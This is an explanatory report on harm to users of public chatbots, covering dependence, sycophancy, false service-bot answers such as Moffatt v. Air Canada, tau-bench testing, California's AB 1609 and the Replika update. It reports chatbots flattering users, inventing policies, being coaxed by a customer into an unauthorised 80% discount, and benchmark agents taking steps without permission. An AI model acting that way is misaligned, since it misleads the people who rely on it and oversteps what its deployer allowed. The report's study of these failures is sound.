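# Public chatbots: harm to users and how well the safeguards work

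## What public chatbots are and how harm to their users is studied

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Nearly all the chatbots companies now offer to the public run on large language models, which are trained on very large collections of text to produce a likely continuation of what a user writes. The same model can draft a letter, explain a refund policy or chat about someone's day, and companies sell it for all of these purposes.

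A companion chatbot is designed or marketed as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is offered for any task, including personal conversation. A service bot answers customers or the public on behalf of an organisation, such as an airline or a city government. A chatbot's deployer is whoever makes it available to the public, whether or not they built the model. An airline that rents a model from a software firm is a deployer, and so is OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT on its own models.

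Users are harmed mainly through emotional dependence and misplaced trust. Emotional dependence is a need for the chatbot's company or reassurance that persists even when these no longer help or are harmful. Misplaced trust is relying on a chatbot's answer more than its accuracy or authority warrants. Organizations that offer chatbots have responded by telling users they are talking to a machine, limiting use, setting rules for conversations about suicide, and checking users' ages.

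Companion chatbots and assistants differ in design and marketing, but people use both kinds for either purpose. JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, argues in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that the distinction is of little use for policy, because the risks come from the underlying language model and from design features that both kinds share.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

About half of US adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to a February survey of 5,119 people for the Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). ChatGPT is used by 44% of adults, and Character.AI by one in ten at most. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. None of the seven chatbots named in the Pew survey is a service bot, which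 people seldom choose to use and instead encounter when they try to reach a help desk.

Adults use chatbots mostly for practical tasks. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42% of adults use them to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Only half of adults use chatbots, so the 10% who seek emotional support are about one in five users.

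A British survey produced a much higher figure. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults about their use of AI in the past year. A third (33%) had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Of the whole sample, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose AI (68%, presumably of that third), while 5% used products built for companionship. The question was broader than Pew's, since "social interaction" can include idle chat. The respondents had also signed up for an experiment with chatbots, which people who avoid the technology are less likely to do.

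Survey wording affects the figures for teenagers even more. The best-known figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises parents on media. It found that 72% had used an "AI companion" at least once, and that 52% did so a few times a month or more. Its definition included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions. A few months later, Pew Research Center asked 13- to 17-year-olds about particular uses and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The 72% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many teenagers have anything like a relationship with a chatbot.

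Younger children use chatbots too. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 and found that 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Among the children who used any AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group said they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Only 5% of all the children surveyed would take such a problem to a chatbot before a person.

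### How a chatbot can produce attachment

The process starts in training. After a model has learned from text, companies collect people's ratings of its answers and adjust it towards the answers that score well. Kirk and colleagues point out that these ratings typically cover brief, isolated exchanges, while users may keep talking to the product for months. A warm or flattering reply pleases at once, but a rating given then doesn't show whether the same manner is still good for the person months later. One result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model grade 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for behaviour that invites a relationship. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

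The chatbot then gives human-like cues when it writes "I", makes jokes, expresses feelings it may not have, and sometimes refers to experiences it has never had. People respond out of long habit, much as they would to a person, and begin sharing personal information. The chatbot usually replies attentively and kindly, which makes it easier for them to share more.

Chatbots are available at any hour, including two in the morning, when friends are asleep. They are also available after a quarrel with a partner, when someone may not be able to confide in the person they would normally turn to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, add that confiding in people has social drawbacks, such as embarrassment or the fear of being a burden, which a chatbot seems to remove. Once someone is used to instant, patient replies, human help can look unreliable by comparison.

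The last feature is memory, which lets a chatbot ask how an interview the user mentioned in an earlier conversation went. This continuity resembles friendship. Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap such memory in emotional conversations because they believe it speeds attachment. The evidence for this is weaker. In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, access to earlier chats made no difference to how appealing people found the model. The trial's results also suggest that short-term ratings overstate a warm model's lasting appeal.

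Shi and colleagues argue that even for users who never went looking for a companion, emotional support from a chatbot often begins as a by-product of ordinary work. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who provoked it, and receives sympathy along with the draft. The good experience raises the person's opinion of what a chatbot can offer, which makes them more likely to turn to one again. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence. If they are right, rules that cover only companion apps miss most of the people affected.

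Shi and colleagues' main evidence is a study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among participants assigned to personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The corresponding changes were 5.4% and 9.5% with open-ended topics, and negligible with non-personal topics. The open-ended group is the fairer test of the argument because nobody told its members to bring up private matters, and their move away from humans was about half as large. Even so, the study required them to use the chatbot every day. A stated preference also doesn't establish dependence, since a person may come to like a chatbot's advice and still manage well without it. Shi and colleagues have shown a plausible first step toward dependence, but how many routine users go further is unknown.

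### Why people trust wrong answers

A language model produces false sentences the same way it produces true ones, by continuing the text plausibly, so the false ones are just as fluent. With people, fluency is a rough guide to knowledge, since a clerk who has to invent a refund rule on the spot will usually hesitate. A chatbot may invent one without hesitating. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but users also become less likely to look for them.

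Users have trouble judging whether a chatbot's answers are accurate. Only 35% of the children in the 2026 survey by Common Sense Media rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones. For a question about their health or body, 12% of the children would go to a chatbot before any person, as would 27% of those who use AI daily. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all adults who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. That is the users' own judgment, however, and someone who already knew whether an answer was accurate would have had less need to ask.

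A service bot has the added authority of an organisation's name. A customer reasonably assumes that an airline knows its own fare rules and has checked what appears on its website, but the model behind the bot may be no more reliable than any other. Checking the bot's answer also takes effort, which for the airline's customer means waiting in a telephone queue. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of companion chatbots, draws on decision-making research which found that people rely more on an AI system when its work takes more effort to check.

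### Kinds of harm

| Harm | What happens to the user | How it usually arises |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | The user keeps needing the chatbot's company or reassurance after it has stopped helping | Attachment |
| Displacement of human contact | Time and confidences go to the chatbot, and friendships weaken | Attachment |
| Reinforced delusion | The chatbot affirms a false belief, and the user drifts away from people who would question it | Sycophancy, often in long conversations |
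| Failure in a crisis | The chatbot misses signs of suicide or self-harm, or responds in a way that adds to the danger | Weak safeguards, sycophancy |
| Financial loss from a false answer | The user spends or forgoes money because a chatbot misstated a price or a rule | Misplaced trust |
| Exposure of confided data | Something the user said in private reaches other people or serves a purpose the user did not expect | Confiding |

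Some of these harms are much easier to establish than others. A customer who lost money can produce a receipt. Research on AI advice also has a clear test for overreliance, which is whether the person accepted a wrong answer. Emotional support has no equivalent test, because nobody can say how much comfort a person should take from a chatbot.

Nguyen and colleagues (November 2026) distinguish emotional reliance, overreliance and relational harm. Emotional reliance is turning to an AI for support and help with one's feelings, which may be harmless or good. It becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the person's autonomy. Relational harm is an adverse outcome that arises within or through the relationship, such as distress that the chatbot provoked. Either form of reliance can occur without relational harm, and vice versa.

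They applied the scheme to 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, after removing those that consisted only of role-play. Several annotators checked each history for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and a visible harm appeared in 10.5%.

The first figure is easy to misread as a sign of harm, because the most common behaviours were treating the chatbot as a real companion and telling it about one's private life, and a contented user may do both. Seeking the chatbot itself as a source of comfort, which Nguyen and colleagues code as emotional dependence, appeared in 16 histories, or 14%, and compulsive return in just one. Five histories contained more than 60% of all the messages that showed any such behaviour, so a few users showed it very intensely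 and many only mildly. The second figure can miss harm, because a transcript includes anger or distress that the user typed, but not a friendship that ended offline unless the user mentions it. The scheme also lists dependence as both a behaviour and a harm, so its categories are less distinct than its definitions suggest.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for policymakers: acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. How long they have to wait depends on the question. Randomized trials are the best evidence of whether chatbots change their users, followed by surveys that question the same people repeatedly over time. One-time surveys are much weaker evidence, and company figures and individual cases are the weakest. The order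 almost reverses when the question is whether a chatbot can fail someone badly, because one authentic conversation log is enough to show that it can.

Most of the severe harms first came to light through lawsuits and news reports. Complaints often quote conversations at length, which can show what a chatbot wrote and when, but the claim that the chatbot caused what followed is an allegation until a court has decided it. These cases also come to notice because they ended badly, so they can't show how common such harm is. JCOTS reports that The New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within about a year. Calculating a risk per user from that count would require knowing how many cases went unreported and how many of these people would have reached a crisis anyway. The same limit applies to conversation logs from people who already believe a chatbot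 harmed them. JCOTS describes one such collection from 19 users, in which chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56.4% of the cases where a user disclosed suicidal thoughts. This is a serious failure, but the percentage can't be generalized to other users.

Company statistics can cover a chatbot's whole user base, which individual cases cannot. But the company decides what to count and what to publish, and outsiders can rarely check. Even a simple total can count the same person twice. Radar Digital notes that OpenAI acknowledges this in its own research, because people may have multiple accounts and devices. A figure for "conversations that show signs of distress" depends on far more decisions about what to count.

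Surveys are the best way to find out how common a use is, as long as readers check how the question was worded, but they are much weaker evidence of cause. Loneliness is the standard example. In the 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 54% of children who used AI daily said they felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. AI may have made the daily users lonelier, but lonely children may equally turn to AI because they have fewer people to talk to. The survey offers some support for the second explanation, since 48% of AI users who found it hard to make friends had discussed their feelings with AI, against 31% of those who found it easy. A third factor could also produce the gap. Teenagers use AI daily more often than 9- to 12-year-olds do, so if teenagers are also lonelier, age would account for part of the difference. The question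 also counted the summaries at the top of search results as AI, and these are unlikely to cause loneliness. Common Sense Media warns that a single survey cannot separate these explanations.

Asking people how chatbots have affected them does not establish the effect, because respondents cannot observe how they would have felt without them. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a poll of 496 Americans, 45% said that chatbots had made no difference to how lonely they felt, 10% said they felt better and 5% said they felt worse.

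A randomized trial supplies that missing comparison. Researchers assign people to conditions at random, so each group has similar proportions of lonely and sociable, and old and young, participants. A later difference between the groups can then be attributed to the conditions. But trials of chatbots have mostly lasted weeks, with volunteers under supervision. They are also unlikely to detect rare disasters, so a reassuring trial result and a lawsuit over severe harm can both be accurate. If, for illustration, a chatbot drove one user in 10,000 into a severe crisis, a trial with 2,000 users would include no such case about four times out of five, while a product with a billion users would produce 100,000 cases.

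Researchers can study rare and dangerous situations by posing as users. For example, they write as a teenager in distress, send the same messages to several products and grade the replies. This puts no vulnerable person at risk, and anyone can repeat the test after an update. In one comparison that JCOTS cites, general-purpose assistants responded appropriately to adolescent mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. This is a reason to treat the two categories separately, even where their uses overlap. Such a test shows only how a product responds to a given script on a given day. Real users write less clearly than testers, and they may send the crucial message only after weeks of conversation, when some safeguards work less well.

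## Air Canada's chatbot and other service bots that gave false answers

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal issued the best-known ruling on whether the customer or the organisation behind a service bot should bear the cost of the bot's false answer. The tribunal is an online body that decides certain claims worth up to C$5,000, according to the law firm AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*.

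### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. In the reply quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page on Air Canada's site that ruled out requests made after the trip.

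Moffatt bought a ticket for $794.98 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars) and the same day phoned an Air Canada agent, who put the bereavement fare at about $380 each way. Five days later Moffatt bought a return ticket for $845.38. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, and months of emails followed. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the bot. The two sides could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt brought a claim.

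The tribunal treated Moffatt's case as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling Moffatt a service, and a company that sells a service to consumers must take reasonable care that what it tells them is accurate.

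Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The case is known for the phrase "separate legal entity", which came from Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided it, rather than from the airline. Rivers used the phrase to describe what the argument implied, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that a chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline is responsible for everything on that site.

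The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not shown why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. Customers have no way of knowing which part is wrong. The link may even have made the answer more convincing, since a reply that links to a page looks like a summary of it.

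Air Canada's last defence relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets. Air Canada never submitted the relevant text, so Rivers rejected the defence without deciding whether such terms could have protected the airline.

Moffatt had asked for $880. Rivers took $380 as the fare each way, added the taxes and charges that a bereaved passenger would also have paid, and awarded the difference of $650.88. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the total came to $812.02. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give a difference of $670.88. Rivers made two addition errors of $10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage.)

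The ruling carries limited weight as a precedent. It comes from a small-claims body whose decisions do not bind courts, and Air Canada submitted little evidence and did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the false answer may have been a sentence that an employee wrote rather than a rule that a language model invented.

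### Four other cases

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by the startup Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. One wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam" saying that Cursor allowed one device per subscription "as a core security feature". According to eWeek, which took the email from a now-deleted Reddit post, Sam was a bot and the policy did not exist. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, presented the episode as a warning to companies that want to replace workers with automation. The bot's human name also hid a possible reason to doubt its answer. A later section covers experiments on labelling service bots as machines.

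New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners with city rules. Reporters tested it the following year, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) lists some of the results. The bot said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. It failed to give the correct minimum wage, and it told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Anyone who followed this advice would have broken the law, mostly at the expense of workers, tenants and shoppers who had never used the bot. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that the city kept the bot online and added a warning not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. In early 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable"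 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. Its designers gave it only prewritten replies because they thought AI was not ready for such users. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a generative AI feature that composed new answers. In May 2023 the bot gave weight-loss advice to Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years. NEDA withdrew Tessa less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, says NEDA's contract covered the upgrade, while NEDA says nobody told it about the change.

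The British discount case is known only from an anonymous forum post. In February 2026 someone who claimed to own a small business wrote on Reddit that a customer had spent an hour talking its chatbot into a discount, which rose from 25% to 80%. The bot then generated a discount code. The shop's system rejected it, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. The customer threatened to sue, according to dev.ua, which summarized the post.

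Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* uses the post to argue that businesses should be bound by their bots' promises under the doctrine of apparent authority. Under that doctrine, a company must honour what its agent promises, whatever the agent's actual instructions, if the company's own conduct led a reasonable customer to believe the agent could promise it. Hinojosa thinks a branded chat window in an official customer-service role is enough to create that belief.

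Moffatt recovered a loss caused by a careless statement. Apparent authority would go further, because the business would have to deliver what the chatbot promised. But the British customer's case is a poor test, because someone who spends an hour coaxing a chatbot towards an 80% discount has good reason to suspect that nobody authorized it. Hinojosa accepts that the customer's conduct made the case easier to resolve. The argument is much stronger for a customer who asks a plain question and believes the reply.

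### Why service bots err

A service bot built on a language model usually works in two steps, and errors can enter at either one. Software searches the organisation's documents for passages that match the customer's question, and the model then writes an answer based on those passages.

The documents a chatbot searches may be out of date, or may contradict each other as Air Canada's chatbot and webpage did. A model that receives only the wrong passage will restate it fluently. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model can still produce an answer, and it will tend to produce a rule that is common in that business. The Cursor email fits this pattern. Its invented policy sounded right because many software subscriptions limit the number of devices, although the published accounts do not establish what went wrong inside the system.

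Customers can cause errors too. The model receives the deployer's instructions and the customer's messages as text in the same conversation, and nothing guarantees that it will give the instructions priority. A sycophantic model, which tends to agree with users, is easier to persuade. By the British owner's account, the customer first got the bot to demonstrate its arithmetic, then had it calculate percentages off an imaginary order, and acted impressed. Each step was harmless enough on its own, but the bot ended up treating the hypothetical discount as a real offer.

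### What each safeguard does

Deployers can instruct the model to answer only from approved text and to link to it. This makes the model less likely to invent answers and lets customers check them against the source. It does not help if the text is wrong, and the model can still misread a correct document. According to TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*, MyCity's answers were meant to come from the city's own websites, yet the bot got the cash law wrong.

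A deployer can use fixed replies written by a person for questions about refunds, fees or legal duties. Staff can review these in advance, and one correction fixes the answer for everyone, but until then any mistake reaches everyone who asks. Seven months before Maxwell's conversation, the head of another eating-disorder organisation complained that Tessa was steering users from "unhealthy" snacks to "healthy" ones. Rauws says this text was scripted, but the researchers who designed Tessa deny writing it. If Rauws is right, Tessa was giving users bad advice in fixed replies before it did so with generative AI.

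Requiring human approval for discounts and refunds limits what a bot can do, whatever it writes. The bot prepares the transaction, but the payment system completes it only after an employee approves. In the British case, the shop's system had a similar effect when it rejected the code, which limited the loss to some trouble and a threatened lawsuit. But a bot can still make promises without approval, and it may do so even when the user hasn't tried to trick it. According to messages described in The Autopian, a Toronto BMW dealership's bot, Quinn, offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car and allegedly replied that his counteroffer of $28,000 "sounds reasonable". A deployer therefore also has to keep the bot from quoting figures it has no power to grant.

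Disclaimers ask users to check a bot's answers but do not make those answers more accurate. A spokesperson for New York City defended MyCity by saying that its disclaimer told users to check. Rivers rejected a similar argument in Moffatt. A shopkeeper who has to read the rules anyway also gains little by asking the bot. The city also seems to have limited the questions MyCity would answer, which prevents some errors but makes the bot less useful. Whether disclaimers protect deployers in court remains unsettled. Hinojosa wants courts to disregard boilerplate warnings on official service channels, and Moffatt offers little guidance because Air Canada never produced its terms.

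Transferring users to a person helps when the bot can't answer, as long as someone is available and knows the rules. NEDA was promoting Tessa just as it shut down its telephone helpline. Moffatt reached a human agent on the day of the first booking and learned the price, but there is no evidence that the agent explained whether passengers could apply after travelling.

### How testers measure reliability

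These incidents show how service bots can fail, but not how often. To measure the failure rate, a deployer needs test conversations with known correct outcomes. A widely used set is τ-bench (tau-bench), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the bot under test a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database of invented customers and orders. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the bot can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so only one outcome is right. A program checks the final database to confirm that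 the bot returned the bottle and changed nothing else, and checks the bot's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

This makes the scoring objective, but a bot can pass despite making mistakes. Yao and colleagues point out that it might process the return without first getting the customer's consent, which breaks the shop's policy. It could also misstate the refund rules and still pass. Air Canada's chatbot misled Moffatt without changing any record, so a high score on such a test would be weak evidence that a bot avoids that kind of error.

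One success is also little evidence of how reliably a bot will handle thousands of similar requests. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older measure, pass@k, requires only one success in k attempts. That suits a programmer who can discard failed attempts, but an airline passenger usually gets only one attempt. To estimate pass^k, testers run each task several times and divide the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs. If a task succeeds in three of four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so its estimate for k = 2 is 50%.

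If a bot has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is about 43% (0.9⁸). For twenty attempts it is about 12%. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, a newer test that requires twenty successes in a row and also grades the records an agent leaves behind. A bot would need a success rate of almost 97% per attempt to have a 50% chance of twenty straight successes.

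Real test sets mix easy and hard tasks, so an average score isn't enough to work out pass^k. A bot that always succeeded on 90% of tasks and always failed on the rest would have a pass^8 of 90%. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, but the measured figure was about 25%, because the model handled some tasks reliably and often failed on others. If a bot regularly fails on one kind of request, its deployer can have a person handle those requests, but the deployer can't predict random failures.

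Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models now routinely solve more than 80% of the older tasks, including those about retail and airlines. In March 2026 Sierra added harder tasks set in a fictional bank with 698 documents. The average banking task requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. Artificial Analysis, which runs the banking test independently, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Newer models may have overtaken them.

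| Test and source | Model | Success on one attempt | Success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 2024 (Yao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | about 61% | about 25% (eight attempts) |
| Airline, 2024 (Yao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | about 35% | not given |
| Banking, March 2026 (Sierra) | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (four attempts) |
| Banking, later in 2026 (Sierra) | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (four attempts) |
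| Banking, 2026 (Artificial Analysis) | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | not given |

At launch, Sierra also gave the models the relevant documents so that they did not have to search. The best model still solved only about 40% of the tasks. Supplying approved text therefore does not guarantee a right answer, because the model also has to apply several rules together and in the right order. Many models did what the customer asked and then took a further step without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a card replacement.

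The banking tasks are designed to be difficult, so a bank cannot use these scores to estimate what share of ordinary questions its bot will get wrong. Some failures on the older tasks may have been caused by errors in the test. Sierra's latest release includes corrections to those tasks, and Princeton University's *Benchmark* page reports results on a cleaned subset of the airline tasks, with separate ratings for consistency and robustness.

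### The voting test and the developer interface

Some wrong answers can cause harm that a refund can't undo, such as a missed vote. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, seven chatbots answered questions about voting logistics in a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

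Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface.

Many service bots use a developer interface, which lets other companies' software send text directly to a model. The public website may add instructions, search and filters to the same model. If Anthropic's explanation is right, a deployer that tries Claude on the website and then builds on the developer interface may lose protections that it saw working. Those protections made little difference if the nonprofit is right. Either way, the deployer has to test the finished bot on the questions its own users will ask. Tessa is a reason to repeat the test after every update, including the supplier's.

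The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British consumer law, published guidance in March 2026 on AI agents that deal with customers. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), businesses are also responsible under that law for what their AI agents do, even if someone else designed or supplied them.

### California's right to reach a person

California has passed a law addressing a different complaint about service bots, that customers can't get past them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), calls this "chatbot purgatory" and says it is especially harmful to people with urgent problems, such as a disputed debt. The governor signed the law on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

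California's AB 1609 applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), bars them from passing off a customer-service chatbot as human. During business hours, they must give customers a simple way to ask for a person, then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the transfer into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes.

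The Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored the bill, and industry groups including the California Bankers Association opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)*. Legislators later softened the bill. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show that an early version gave businesses five minutes and required them to set up a complaint process for customers who could not reach an agent.

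The final law has considerable gaps. The 15-minute limit does not cover requests by email, web form or voicemail, and hospitals are exempt for most of their communications. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, so a customer who never reaches anyone can't sue under it. MyCity was a city government's bot, Tessa a charity's and the discount bot a small business's, so the law would have covered none of them.

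AB 1609 also does not require a bot's answers to be accurate. A right to reach a person is most useful to customers who know that the bot's answer is wrong, and Moffatt had no reason to think it was before paying. A Californian in the same position would still have to bring a claim under the ordinary law of misrepresentation, which the bill leaves unchanged.

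## Replika and the loss of a companion after a product change

Replika is the best-studied case of users reacting to a chatbot update as if they had lost a person. Luka, which Eugenia Kuyda co-founded, released the companion chatbot in November 2017. Kuyda says it grew out of a chatbot she made from the text messages of a friend who died in 2015.

Basic conversation with a Replika is free. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists subscriptions at $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers can make voice calls and choose whether their Replika is a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Until February 2023, a subscription also included erotic roleplay. Roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their Replika, so the company earned money from romantic attachment. The company reported more than 30 million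 registered users in 2024, but De Freitas and colleagues put active users at 2.5 million.

They also asked 101 people from Replika forums on Reddit to rate their relationships with various people and products. These users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and only a close family member scored higher. They were committed users and perhaps unusually withdrawn, since they felt about as close to colleagues as to apps and brands. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026).

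### Comfort and dependence

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) summarizes interviews in which 18 Replika users described the relationship as rewarding and good for their well-being, partly because the chatbot seemed accepting and did not judge them. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,000 student users, and 3% said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

The 3% is about 30 people. Their accounts should be taken seriously, but they can't know what would have happened without the app. The survey also covered only people who were still using Replika, so it missed anyone who had left because it made them feel worse. The 3% therefore can't be compared with a number of users harmed.

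In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius and colleagues describe damage to mental health from emotional dependence on Replika among users of its forum. De Freitas and colleagues object that this and similar studies are anecdotal and can't separate harm caused by Replika from problems its users already had. Forum posts also overrepresent people with something to complain about or celebrate.

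In *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), Do, Yuan and colleagues report that their interviewees felt validated by their companions and used them to rehearse social situations. They also analyzed social media posts over time and found more signs of distress among companion users. One of the researchers, Talayeh Aledavood, warned in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) that "we don’t yet know what these systems are doing to us." A later section covers randomized trials, including a 21-day trial of Replika.

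### The update of February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content on the app. It gave Luka, Replika's developer, 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its global annual revenue. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide.

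Luka did not warn users about the change. Replikas that had reciprocated sexual messages now replied "let's change the subject", and users didn't know why or for how long. On Reddit, they described feeling rejected and heartbroken, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Kuyda said that Replika was never intended for erotic conversation, but users pointed out that the company had used sexually suggestive advertising.

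On 24 March, Luka let users return to the earlier version of Replika, which included erotic roleplay, but only if they had signed up before 1 February. The Italian authority continued its case and in 2025 fined Luka €5 million over its handling of personal data and its failure to verify users' ages.

### What users wrote afterwards

De Freitas and colleagues used the update as a natural experiment. They collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 users had written in Replika forums in January and February 2023, and used software to classify their tone. After 3 February, posts rose from 93 a day to 374. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, or from about 25% of all posts to 38%. They found no comparable shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the season and a general dislike of updates probably don't explain the change.

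De Freitas and colleagues have weaker evidence on mental health. They counted posts with phrases such as "I feel alone", which rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. Mentions of "refund" rose from 3 to 321, which they treat as a sign that users had devalued the product. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad, they found explicit sadness in only 65, and 40 tied the sadness to the total loss of the Replika. The counts also cannot show whether individual users got worse, because upset users may have posted more.

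The researchers also tested whether "mourning" was just a strong word for annoyance at losing a product. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things they used or loved had ceased to exist. The users expected to be about as disappointed by the loss of their Replika as by the loss of a favourite app (75 out of 100 for both). But they expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than any other product, including a favourite brand (47), though less than a pet (75).

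### The same companion or a different one?

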